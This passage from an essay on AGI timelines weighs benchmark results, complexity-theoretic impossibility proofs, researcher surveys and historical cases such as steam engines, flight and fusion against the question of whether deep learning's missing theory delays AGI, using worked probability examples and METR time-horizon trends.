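A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The foundation uses the Standard harness for like-for-like comparisons because it does not favour any company's models. The Provider Adapter harness let Astra use features that OpenAI had designed to control what a model keeps in view during a long session. Both of Astra's scores date from the same day, so the 37-point gap between them comes from the software rather than from progress over time. The score of 62.7 percent is the fair one to compare with those of earlier models.

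However, the higher score suggests that much of what Astra lacked in these games was a good way to remember what had happened, and that engineers could supply one without a new theory of learning.

Astra can learn an unfamiliar game from fairly little experience, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. Once critics publish a test that AI fails, companies have a reason to work on it, so a high score is weaker evidence of general ability than one on a test nobody had prepared for. Even so, a weakness that looked fundamental in March had largely disappeared by September.

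Another sceptic made a similar mistake in 2025. He or she put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1 percent, partly because agents performed poorly and seemed unlikely to improve quickly. The longest 50 percent time horizon was then about three and a half hours, and by the following March it was at least sixteen hours. The sceptic also set a demanding standard for AGI, that it learn from as few examples as a person does, and a long time horizon does not show that an agent can do this.

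### Proofs that learning is too hard

Other critics rely on computational complexity, the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved an early result of this kind for a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which is either on or off. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of parameters would make the network classify a given set of examples correctly. This means that an efficient method for deciding it would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found an efficient method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

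Engineers nevertheless train much larger networks every day. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out that the theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that every practical training problem is hard. It does show that good parameters can exist even when no procedure can find them in a reasonable time. Blum and Rivest also fixed the size of the network, whereas engineers can make theirs larger. The image classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained was large enough to fit even random labels.

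Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a much bolder claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argued that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, whatever learning method engineers use. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), a reply by Michael Guerzhoy, sets out the learning problem that they studied. A learner receives pairs of situations and behaviours, drawn from a probability distribution D. It has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that meets this condition with a reasonable probability:

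Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a new situation and n is the size of its description. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those appropriate in s, so |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The required margin over guessing, ε(n), may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If there are two possible behaviours, one of them right, and the margin is 1/n, the program has to be right only 50.1 percent of the time when n = 1,000.

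The theorem would therefore be very strong, since it rules out even programs that barely beat guessing. In outline, the proof runs as follows.

1. Start with a problem that complexity theorists already consider intractable. Someone supplies examples and promises that either a short program predicts them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to tell which is true.
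2. Suppose that an efficient learner for human behaviour exists, and give it these examples.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. If it beats chance, a perfect short program exists. If it doesn't, none does.
4. The learner has now solved the intractable problem efficiently, which is impossible, so no such learner exists.

Guerzhoy's objection applies to step 2. The proof allows D to be any distribution, but a system that learns human behaviour has to succeed only on human behaviour, which doesn't guarantee that it would also work on examples constructed to be as hard as possible. For example, if each situation were a random number, the right behaviour could be to give the last digit of that number after encryption with a secret key. A short program containing the key would always be right, but anyone who could find that program from examples alone could break the cipher. Human behaviour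 does not usually depend on a secret key in this way.

To repair the proof, its defenders would need to define "human-like" precisely and argue that such behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst case. They would also need to consider what Guerzhoy calls inductive biases, a learning system's built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns to others. A system with suitable biases might learn human behaviour easily and fail on ciphers.

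Language models give some evidence about how hard human behaviour is to learn. A model like Chinchilla typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 percent, while guessing at random among tens of thousands of tokens would give less than 0.01 percent. So at least one kind of human behaviour, writing, can be learned far better than chance. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become larger, and predicting a word is much easier than running a laboratory. But anyone who uses the theorem as a forecast has to explain why the rest of human behaviour should be so much harder to learn than writing.

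### No free lunch

In 1996, David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorem for machine learning: no method predicts unseen cases better than any other, or better than guessing, when results are averaged over all possible patterns. This seems to be a problem for every learning method.

Suppose, for example, that the answers to three yes-or-no questions describe an object, which gives eight possible descriptions, and that each description has a label of 0 or 1. A learner sees six of the eight labels and has to predict the other two. What it has seen is consistent with all four possibilities for those two labels (00, 01, 10 and 11). Whatever it predicts, it will get both labels right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last. Averaged over these four cases, it gets one of the two labels right, the same as tossing a coin.

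The calculation assumes that all 256 assignments are equally likely. With more inputs, almost all assignments have no pattern, so a learner that finds patterns gains nothing on average. The random-label experiment comes close to these conditions. After training on random labels, the network did no better than guessing on new images, but with the true labels it got most of them right. Photographs of real things follow patterns that the network could use.

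The theorem also applies to brains, which would do no better than networks in a world without patterns, so it can't show that people will keep an advantage over machines. It does show that any proof that a learning method will succeed must describe the data as well as the method.

### What researchers think about scaling

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 percent of the 475 researchers who responded thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The survey accompanied a report that a panel of 24 researchers worked on between summer 2024 and spring 2025 (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025).

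According to AAAI (2025), 67 percent of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Most of them therefore had no direct view of unpublished work at the leading companies, though they also had less financial interest in scaling. The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. Large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers was only starting to become widespread at the time, so some respondents may have counted it as a new approach and others as a current one.

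Francesca Rossi, who chaired the panel, expects that if anyone ever builds AGI, it will combine neural networks with structured reasoning. IBM, which reports her view in *Beyond big models*, is not a neutral source because it is researching the idea itself. The view is common, though. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* cites a finding that 84 percent of AI professionals consider neural networks alone insufficient.

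Many researchers who doubt current methods still expect AGI. In a survey described by Tech Brew (2025), 51 percent of researchers said AI research would inevitably lead to it and 24 percent disagreed, but the question did not mention a date. AI Impacts asked researchers for dates in December 2024, while the AAAI panel was at work. Those invited included people who had published at AAAI's conference, according to Portfolio, and their combined answers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. The two surveys are consistent if researchers expect new methods to arrive in the meantime.

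The small Cybernews poll of October 2026 is more revealing because it put both questions to the same 103 people. According to Playtech, 52.4 percent (54 people) said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 percent thought they might be. But 68 people said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. The two groups add up to 122, so at least 19 respondents must have given both answers. Someone who thinks AGI already exists is unlikely to think it still needs a breakthrough, so most of these people presumably expect the breakthrough soon. Only 3.9 percent of the sample thought AGI could never be built. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that a larger share, 69.6 percent, thought superintelligence would need a breakthrough.

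An invented forecast shows how much doubt about current methods affects a fifty-year timeline. Suppose a forecaster gives current methods a 25 percent chance of being enough for AGI, and in that case expects AGI within fifty years with 90 percent probability. If current methods are not enough, researchers have to find and develop another, with some probability q of doing so in time. The total probability of AGI within fifty years is

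0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × q

This falls below 50 percent only if q is less than about 37 percent. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure that current methods will fail and still think a timeline under fifty years is more likely than not.

The value of q depends on how quickly a new method can develop. The sceptic who gave AGI less than a 0.1 percent chance within seven years expected another approach to replace language models eventually, but thought it extremely unlikely that one would go from an idea to AGI that quickly. A commenter replied that large language models had been little more than a paper or two in 2018, and that seven years later they could pass doctoral exams and solve olympiad mathematics. The sceptic answered that they still weren't AGI after those seven years. That is a reasonable defence of a seven-year forecast, but fifty years would leave time for seven successive attempts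 of that length.

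## Has technology had to wait for theory before?

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, told a leading machine learning conference that the field had become alchemy. He and his colleague Ben Recht were accepting an award for an old paper of theirs, and he complained that researchers relied on tricks that worked for reasons nobody understood. Synced (2017) reported that the remark provoked Yann LeCun, then at Facebook. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. He wrote that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, and gave the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as examples.

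LeCun's explanation was that theorists like simple phenomena and take up complicated ones only when they have practical importance. He also thought insisting on theory could do harm. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, even though the networks worked.

Rahimi's complaint was narrower than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he said that the problem was not one of theory and that alchemical methods speed researchers up. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what experienced builders already knew. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht added that they cared more about controlled experiments than about mathematics, and were not asking anyone to invent less. Neither side thought that deep learning would stall for lack of a theory.

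### Steam before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a spray of cold water condensed the steam, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The spray also cooled the cylinder, and much of the next charge of steam went into reheating it. James Watt solved this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, a design he patented in 1769, and his engines used roughly half as much fuel.

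By 1824 steam engines were draining mines, driving ships and spinning cotton. Yet the French engineer Sadi Carnot wrote in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* that their theory was "very little understood" and that people were still trying to improve them "almost by chance". He wanted to know whether engines could be improved for ever or whether there was a limit that no design could pass.

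1. Heat can do work only when it passes from a hot body to a colder one.
2. An ideal engine could also run backwards, using up work to carry the heat back to the hot body.
3. Suppose another engine got more work out of the same heat. Part of that work could drive the ideal engine backwards and return all the heat, and the rest would be free. Repeating the cycle would give unlimited work from nothing.
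4. That is impossible, so no engine can beat the ideal one, whether it runs on steam, air or alcohol vapour.

In modern terms, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures counted from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, this is 1 − 293/373, or about 21 percent. Watt's engines managed only a few percent. Carnot wrongly believed that an engine moves heat without using any of it up. Rudolf Clausius corrected this in 1850 and kept the limit.

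A limit of this kind for deep learning would still not show when anyone will reach it. Carnot's did not date any engine.

Meanwhile, engineers had measurements. From 1811, a monthly report listed how much water Cornwall's pumping engines raised per bushel of coal. The average rose for about three decades without help from thermodynamics, then stopped rising in the 1840s. Nothing in the figures showed in advance where the rise would end. METR's time horizons are a similar record.

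Newcomen's steam engine came before thermodynamics, but it relied on atmospheric pressure, which scientists had established in the previous century. In *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier?*, the historian Anton Howes questions the standard story that the engine was possible only because of discoveries such as Evangelista Torricelli's work on the vacuum in the 1640s. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas*, historians of science mostly credit tinkering, while the economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks the industrial revolution needed mechanics who knew Robert Boyle's work on air pressure. Like Newcomen's engine, deep learning draws on earlier theory, such as calculus and statistics, even though it lacks a full theory of its own.

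### Flight on measured numbers

The Wright brothers had a formula for lift, though not an explanation of it:

lift = k · S · V² · C

S is the area of the wing, V the speed of the air, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The constant k is the same for every wing. Engineers had long put it at 0.005, in the units of the time, but the brothers' own trials gave about 0.0033, so the accepted value overstated lift by about half. Their 1901 glider had produced far less lift than they expected. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured C for many miniature wings, and they made their first powered flight on 17 December 1903.

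Theorists were working on lift at the same time. Martin Kutta published part of the mathematics in 1902, and Nikolai Zhukovsky published a general theorem in 1906. Ludwig Prandtl's theory of wings of finite length followed during the First World War. Simon and colleagues use the aeroplane as a precedent for deep learning, and point out that the theory later led to better aircraft.

The Wrights' method closely resembles the use of scaling laws. They measured constants on small models and used them to design a machine too expensive to build by trial and error. But they also knew the finished machine had to lift its own weight and a pilot, and they could calculate the lift this required. AI researchers have no equivalent target, because nobody can calculate the loss at which a model becomes transformative.

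### Physics first: chain reactions and fusion

It is hard to imagine anyone building a nuclear reactor by tinkering. Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, before anyone had found an element that could sustain one. A neutron would break up an atom, releasing more neutrons, which would break up more atoms. If each breakup causes r others on average, one breakup leads to an average of rⁿ breakups after n generations. That number shrinks toward zero if r is below 1 and grows if r is above 1.

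Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium. Within months several groups had measured that each split releases two or three neutrons, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The researchers knew from physics which number to measure and what value it had to reach. Physics also made possible a fair forecast that no one could have made in 1933. In July 1941 a British committee estimated that the material for a first atomic bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, and the United States tested one in July 1945.

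Fusion had at least as good a start. By the end of the 1930s physicists had worked out how it powers the stars, and in 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb. In 1955 the engineer John Lawson calculated what a reactor would need. For the easiest fuel, at over 100 million degrees, the number of particles per cubic metre multiplied by the number of seconds they hold their heat must exceed roughly 10²⁰. That year the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted controlled fusion power within two decades, but no power station runs on fusion yet. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet after its lasers had put in 2.05, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

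The trouble was that physicists understood the reaction much better than the hot gas in which it takes place. The gas is turbulent and loses heat in ways that proved very hard to calculate. Simon and colleagues see much the same difficulty in deep learning, where the training rule is fully known but its results are hard to calculate.

| Goal | Did theory come first? | Could anyone predict the date? |
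|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Air pressure did, thermodynamics did not | No |
| Aeroplane | No, only a formula with measured constants | No |
| Chain reaction | Yes | Not in 1933, roughly by 1941 |
| Fusion power | Yes, for the reaction itself | No, and the forecast of 1955 failed |
| Gold from lead | No | It never came by chemical means |

LeCun is right that engineers can succeed without the theory that later explains their work. Fusion shows that even with good physics, we may not know when a technology will arrive. The only reasonably accurate forecast in the table was supported by physics, as well as by recent measurements and a wartime budget.

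### The projects that nobody lists

All five devices on LeCun's list worked, so the list can't show whether having a theory makes a project more likely to succeed. Suppose that 1,000 projects begin without a theory and 5 percent of them succeed, while ten begin with a theory and half succeed. Of the 55 successes, 50, or 91 percent, would have come before their theory, so LeCun's "almost always" would be true even though a project with a theory was ten times as likely to succeed. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the real ones, because people rarely record failed projects. One failure that was recorded is Samuel Langley's aeroplane, which crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew.

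Alchemy is the best-known failure. *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (Quanta Magazine, 2021), a column that mostly sides with LeCun, describes alchemy both as a useful forerunner of chemistry and as a field that "overpromised and underdelivered". A lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus and a gold atom has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange only electrons, so no alchemical recipe could have turned lead into gold. The alchemists had no way of knowing this, since the physics that explains it arrived only in the twentieth century. Deep learning could have a similar hidden limit.

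Alchemists, however, never made any gold, while AI models have improved for years on most tests researchers have devised. This difference matters, but partial success can also mislead. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned more about how easy chess is for a machine than about how close AGI was. The first feats machines manage tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

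Cryptography shows another way practice without theory can go wrong. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post about the dispute by a cryptography teacher, compares the field before Claude Shannon's theory, and before the work of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, to alchemy. For about three centuries, many people thought the Vigenère cipher was unbreakable, until Friedrich Kasiski published a general method for breaking it in 1863. Watt could see how much coal an engine burned, but someone whose cipher has been broken may never find out. Trial and error works best when failures are obvious, as they usually are in programming and mathematics.

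Natural selection produced human brains with no engineers and no theory. As a commenter on an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky observed, it did not select for skill at biochemistry or computer science, yet people can do both, so it must have produced some more general ability. This is good evidence that intelligence does not require a designer who understands it, but poor evidence about how long the search should take. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years after the first neurons, and anyone who asks how long it takes necessarily lives on a planet where it succeeded, even if it fails almost everywhere else.

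### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* in October 2017, two months before Rahimi's speech. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which a room slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reacted, compared with 10 percent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but makes it socially safe to leave. He expected no event to make it socially safe to react to the approach of AGI.

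Yudkowsky argued, in part, that to know AGI is decades away, someone would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard they are to find. He doubted that anyone would know this before the work was finished. He used the lack of understanding to argue against confident long timelines, whereas Venky1024 used it as a reason to doubt short ones.

He added that progress depends on whoever knows most, so a typical expert can easily miss it. Experts also judge difficulty by their present tools, even though a student in 2017 could probably do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier. At one conference he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One chose Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to work out what a pronoun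 refers to. The best programs then scored 50 to 60 percent, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90. Within months, a result of about 70 percent appeared.

His historical examples mostly hold up, with corrections.

- **Wilbur Wright.** Yudkowsky writes that in 1901 Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. The source is Wright himself, who told the story against himself in a speech in Paris in 1908. The remark followed the disappointing glider trials, and by the end of 1902, with a much better glider, the brothers were planning an engine.
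- **Enrico Fermi.** In 1939 Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, on Yudkowsky's account. Szilard recalled that Fermi put the chance at about ten percent, which matches, but this was early in the year, before anyone had measured the neutrons, and almost four years before the reactor ran. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi later said "fifty years", but admits that he lost the citation, so that part should not count.
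- **Ernest Rutherford.** Yudkowsky has Rutherford dismissing energy from fission as "moonshine" in 1933, when nobody had discovered fission. Rutherford was talking about breaking up atoms by firing particles at them, which did use more energy than it released. His mistake was to assume that physicists would find no other way.

Wright and Fermi both changed their minds at least a year before they succeeded, when they got better measurements. Builders can therefore misjudge the date badly and still correct themselves before the last moment.

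A surprise also doesn't always show that the forecast was bad. Another commenter gave the example of someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Each roll has a 1 in 20 chance of success, so the expected number of remaining rolls is always 20, even just before the 1 comes up. Someone who predicts "twenty more" at that point has made no error. If AGI depends on an insight that could come in any year, a sound forecast made the year before AGI arrives might look just as wrong.

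Yudkowsky expected experts to find an AI impressive in conversation only when it was in effect already an AGI. That now looks wrong. A later commenter pointed out that ChatGPT seemed pretty smart in conversation, but few people considered it an AGI.

Yudkowsky also chose examples in which the experts were too pessimistic. Bhabha was as well placed in 1955 as Fermi was in 1939, and he was too optimistic by at least half a century. Yudkowsky's more general claim, that confident predictions are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead, applies to both men. It counts equally against anyone who is sure that AGI is more than fifty years away or that it will arrive by 2030.

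## Does missing theory make the date later or only less certain?

Several people who replied to *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning* agreed with Venky1024 that expert forecasts deserve little trust, but doubted that this puts AGI any further away. They were questioning the last step of the argument, from unreliable forecasts to scepticism about short timelines.

### Would a theory have made the experts more reliable?

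One commenter distrusted the experts but rejected Venky1024's reason for it. The objection relies on a rule of probability that Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. A wicked life proved that a woman was a witch. A good life proved it too, because witches pretend to be virtuous. Yudkowsky's point is that an observation can support a claim only if its absence would have counted against the claim. In symbols,

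P(H) = P(H|E) · P(E) + P(H|¬E) · P(¬E)

where H is the claim, E is the observation, ¬E is its absence, and P(H|E) is the probability of H once E is known. The probability that someone gives H beforehand has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give it afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

If learning that experts have no theory lowers our trust in their forecasts, learning that they had one would have to raise it. One commenter disagreed that it should, citing symbolic AI, the rule-based approach of Simon and Minsky's day. Fifty years earlier, its researchers had understood their models far better than deep learning researchers understand theirs, yet anyone who trusted their timelines would have been misled. The commenter concluded that a lack of theory can't be very strong evidence against trusting experts.

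The rule settles the direction of the change but leaves its size open. Rearranging it gives

P(H) − P(H|¬E) = [P(E) / P(¬E)] · [P(H|E) − P(H)]

The left side is the trust a reader loses on learning that there is no theory. It equals the trust that a theory would have added, multiplied by the odds that the experts had one. In this invented example, two readers start by giving the experts a 30 percent chance of being reliable.

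| Reader | Chance that the experts have a theory | Trust if they do | Trust if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a theory | 80% | 35% | 10% |
| Doubts there is one | 10% | 60% | 27% |

For the first reader, a theory would add only five points, but the lack of one removes twenty. Contrary to what the commenter concluded, the lack of a theory can therefore be strong evidence against the experts, but only for someone who expected them to have one. A reader who already knew that engineers build these models largely by trial and error has little to adjust. That reader may trust the experts very little, but the forum post is no reason to trust them less.

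Symbolic AI is also a poor test of the rule. Its researchers understood their own programs but had no theory of what general intelligence requires. The rule compares the same experts with and without a theory, but the researchers of 1971 and 2021 differed in many other ways, including what their programs could already do. Even if a theory raised the chance of a reliable forecast from 5 to 15 percent, most forecasts by people with a theory would still fail.

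The same distinction weakens Venky1024's argument. A theory of what general intelligence requires would greatly improve a forecast, but hardly anyone thought AI researchers had one, so its absence is not new information. Outsiders are more likely to assume that researchers understand their own programs, but the history of symbolic AI suggests that such understanding does little to improve a forecast.

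The commenter had better reasons to distrust expert forecasts. Experts give different answers when someone rephrases the question, as the AI Impacts surveys show, and the commenter knew of no field in which specialists without an incentive to forecast well did noticeably better than trained amateurs with a good record. Another commenter added that most people who build AI have spent almost no time forecasting it. These are reasons to look for other methods, but by themselves they don't indicate what date those methods will give.

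### Ignorance on both sides

Another commenter pointed out that the argument "cuts both ways". The claim that deep learning will fail because it lacks a particular ingredient also depends on an understanding of deep learning, so if nobody understands it well, that claim deserves less confidence too. The commenter thought many people should become more agnostic about every timeline, including their own.

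A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, shows what this does to the numbers. If T is the wait, m its median and σ the standard deviation of its natural logarithm, then

P(T < t) = Φ( ln(t/m) / σ )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With σ at 0.5, about two thirds of the probability lies within a factor of 1.6 of the median, which for a median of 30 years means between 18 and 49 years. With σ at 1.2, the factor is 3.3 and the range is 9 to 100 years. The medians and spreads in the table are illustrative.

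| Forecaster | Median wait | σ | Under 10 years | Under 50 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 30 years | 0.5 | 1% | 85% | 15% |
| Optimist, less certain | 30 years | 1.2 | 18% | 66% | 34% |
| Sceptic | 80 years | 0.5 | under 0.01% | 17% | 83% |
| Sceptic, less certain | 80 years | 1.2 | 4% | 35% | 65% |

Admitting ignorance more than doubles the probability the optimist assigns to a wait of over fifty years, so Venky1024 is right that people with confident short timelines should be less confident. It also doubles the probability the sceptic assigns to a wait of under fifty years. The gap between their forecasts shrinks from more than sixty percentage points to about thirty, although neither forecaster changes their median.

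Whether the optimist's date has become later depends on which summary of the forecast is used. The median is still 30 years. The average wait rises from 34 to 62 years because a few very late dates pull it up, while the most likely date moves earlier, from 23 years away to 7.

Published timelines already allow for a lot of ignorance. Toby Ord's 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which a lognormal curve would need a σ of about 1.4 to match. In his article for Forethought, Ord justifies this breadth by the disagreement among experts, arguing that a forecaster with a narrow range has to believe that equally well-informed people are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly. He notes that the leading estimates Epoch AI collected in 2023 all had 80 percent intervals at least fifty years wide. A critic who widens such a forecast again because deep learning lacks a theory may be counting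 the same ignorance twice.

### Can ignorance justify an early date?

Not everyone accepts that ignorance should make a forecaster take early dates more seriously. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), a sceptical essay, argues against giving AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving within ten years. If ignorance justified that figure, it would justify the same figure for advanced nanotechnology, a nuclear catastrophe and a collapse of the world's financial system. With thirty such events, all independent, the chance that at least one would happen within the decade is

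1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent

History has not been that eventful, so the essay suggests giving each event a much lower probability. It also argues that nobody is that ignorant about AGI, because AGI would result from a broad trend that people can observe. In late 2018 the author thought that trend was slow, having seen no breakthrough since March 2016 comparable to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The essay put the chance of AGI within ten years at 1 or 2 percent at most.

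This is a fair criticism of the wide forecasts in the table. The optimist's 18 percent for the first ten years comes from the shape of the curve, and a forecaster with good evidence against an early date should remove it. If the optimist rules out the first ten years and rescales the rest, the median moves from 30 to 39 years, and the chance of a wait over fifty years rises from 34 to 41 percent. Ignorance can therefore make the date later if a forecaster knows the near future well and the distant future poorly. Many people could reasonably have believed they were in that position in 2018 or 2021. The adjusted forecast still gives a 59 percent chance of arrival within fifty years.

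By the essay's own test, the past few years favour shorter timelines, so the near future is harder to rule out now. According to the essay, short timelines would mean ground-breaking results "all the time", such as a program that trains on a single game and then plays many others well. GPT-6 Astra comes close to this with its performance on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, though its training was far broader.

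### What a late date requires

One commenter asked Venky1024 for the probability of AGI within fifty years. The commenter agreed if Venky1024 only meant that it was below 90 percent, but strongly disagreed if Venky1024 meant below 10 percent, and asked how anyone could be that confident when a lot can happen in fifty years.

Some claims deserve a very low probability from the start. Karnofsky's example is a founder who says their startup will be the next Google. Hardly any of the perhaps millions of startups become anything like Google, so the founder needs exceptional evidence. There is no comparable success rate for projects that lack a theory, because nobody has counted the failures.

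Trusting experts less makes the date later if the forecaster falls back on something more pessimistic. Suppose the experts' forecasts imply an 85 percent chance of AGI within fifty years, and the forecaster's alternative is a base rate of 12 percent, close to Davidson's central figure. Cutting the experts' weight from 80 percent to 40 percent then lowers the combined chance from 70 percent to 41 percent. But a forecaster who falls back on METR's trend may get an earlier date than the experts'. The missing theory doesn't determine which fallback is better.

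A more direct argument for a late date is that AGI requires a theory that nobody has yet. Let q be the probability that this is true, a the chance of AGI within fifty years if it is false, and b the chance if it is true. The total is

P(AGI within fifty years) = (1 − q) · a + q · b

Conservation of expected evidence applies here again. The claim is that AGI will arrive within fifty years, and we might discover whether building it requires a theory. All the inputs below are illustrative.

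| q: a new theory is required | a: chance if it is not | b: chance if it is | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| 80% | 90% | 30% | 42% |
| 100% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 95% | 90% | 5% | 9% |

Suppose the chance of AGI within fifty years is 90 percent if no new theory is required and 30 percent if one is. The overall chance then falls below one half only if the probability that a theory is required exceeds two thirds, and it never falls below 30 percent. To get below 10 percent, a sceptic also has to believe that the theory would almost certainly come too late. If the chance of AGI in time is 5 percent when a theory is required, the probability that one is required has to exceed 94 percent. If that chance is zero, the probability still has to exceed 89 percent. The sceptic could instead lower the 90 percent figure, but that means arguing that AGI would probably take more than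 fifty years even if no theory were required, so the missing theory would no longer be the reason.

The value of b depends on two further guesses. I multiplied a 60 percent chance of finding the theory in time by a 50 percent chance of then using it to build AGI before the fifty years are up, which gives the 30 percent in the table. The second step may be quicker than it once would have been. A commenter reminded Venky1024 that AGI needs many things besides algorithms, including cheap chips, fast connections between them, software for running large clusters, and companies willing to pay for it all. Even if nobody had made any progress on algorithms since the 1950s, the rest would be ready when the right algorithm appeared. Venky1024 accepted that these other advances were real.

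Evidence about q is mixed, but deep learning's success without a theory tends to lower q. If a forecaster starts with q at 50 percent and thinks the progress of the past five years was twice as likely if AGI requires no new theory, they should lower q to a third, which raises the total from 60 to 70 percent. Venky1024's second premise, that engineers succeed by trial and error, is in this respect evidence against a late date. A sceptic can answer that theory becomes necessary only near the end, so progress so far was equally likely either way and q should not change. But by Yudkowsky's rule, a sceptic who would treat a stall as evidence that theory is required must also treat continued progress as evidence that it isn't.

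### A trend with no known end

Venky1024's objection is much stronger against trends than against experts. The most persuasive evidence for short timelines comes from curves that researchers measured and then extended, and without a theory nobody can say where such a curve will stop.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that scaling laws have held while models grew a millionfold, but calls them "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" that may break down beyond the range anyone has tried. Even if they hold, the benefits may not keep pace. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved as the scaling laws predicted. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that the trends must eventually level off, and that a simple power law cannot predict when.

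*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which helped establish these laws, expressed the hope that a theory would explain their limitations. It compared the laws to thermodynamics and the missing theory to statistical mechanics, which explains heat through the motion of particles. Theorists have made some progress since then. For example, Cagnetta and colleagues can derive an exponent for small models from the statistics of text. But *High-Dimensional Statistics* reports that the rigorous theory of scaling still does not cover transformers, the type of network the laws originally described.

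METR's time horizons have even less theory behind them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They stress that calculating a model's horizon doesn't involve its release date. The exponential trend appears only when the horizons are plotted against time. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the trend, but they call it "entirely empirical".

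METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how difficulty rises for tasks that take months. The finding doesn't make recent progress look slower, because by METR's figures the best models took almost two years to get from 3.5 minutes to one hour, which covers most of the range where difficulty barely rises, and only nine months to get from one hour to more than five.

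A ceiling could be quite close without showing up in the data. If growth follows a logistic curve with a ceiling K, and x is the horizon that an exponential trend predicts, then while the starting value is far below K, the actual horizon is about

x / (1 + x/K)

When the exponential predicts a tenth of the ceiling, the actual horizon is only 9 percent lower than predicted. METR's confidence intervals are too wide for it to detect so small a difference. The actual horizon falls to half the prediction when the exponential reaches the ceiling, which would be hard to miss. Getting from the first point to the second takes 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at four months each. A forecaster might therefore see no sign of a limit about a year before its effect is obvious.

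In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) tried to locate the limit by fitting a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. Its average squared error was much smaller than that of METR's exponential, about 27 compared with 340. The comparison favours the logistic curve because it was fitted to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted the logarithms, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are.

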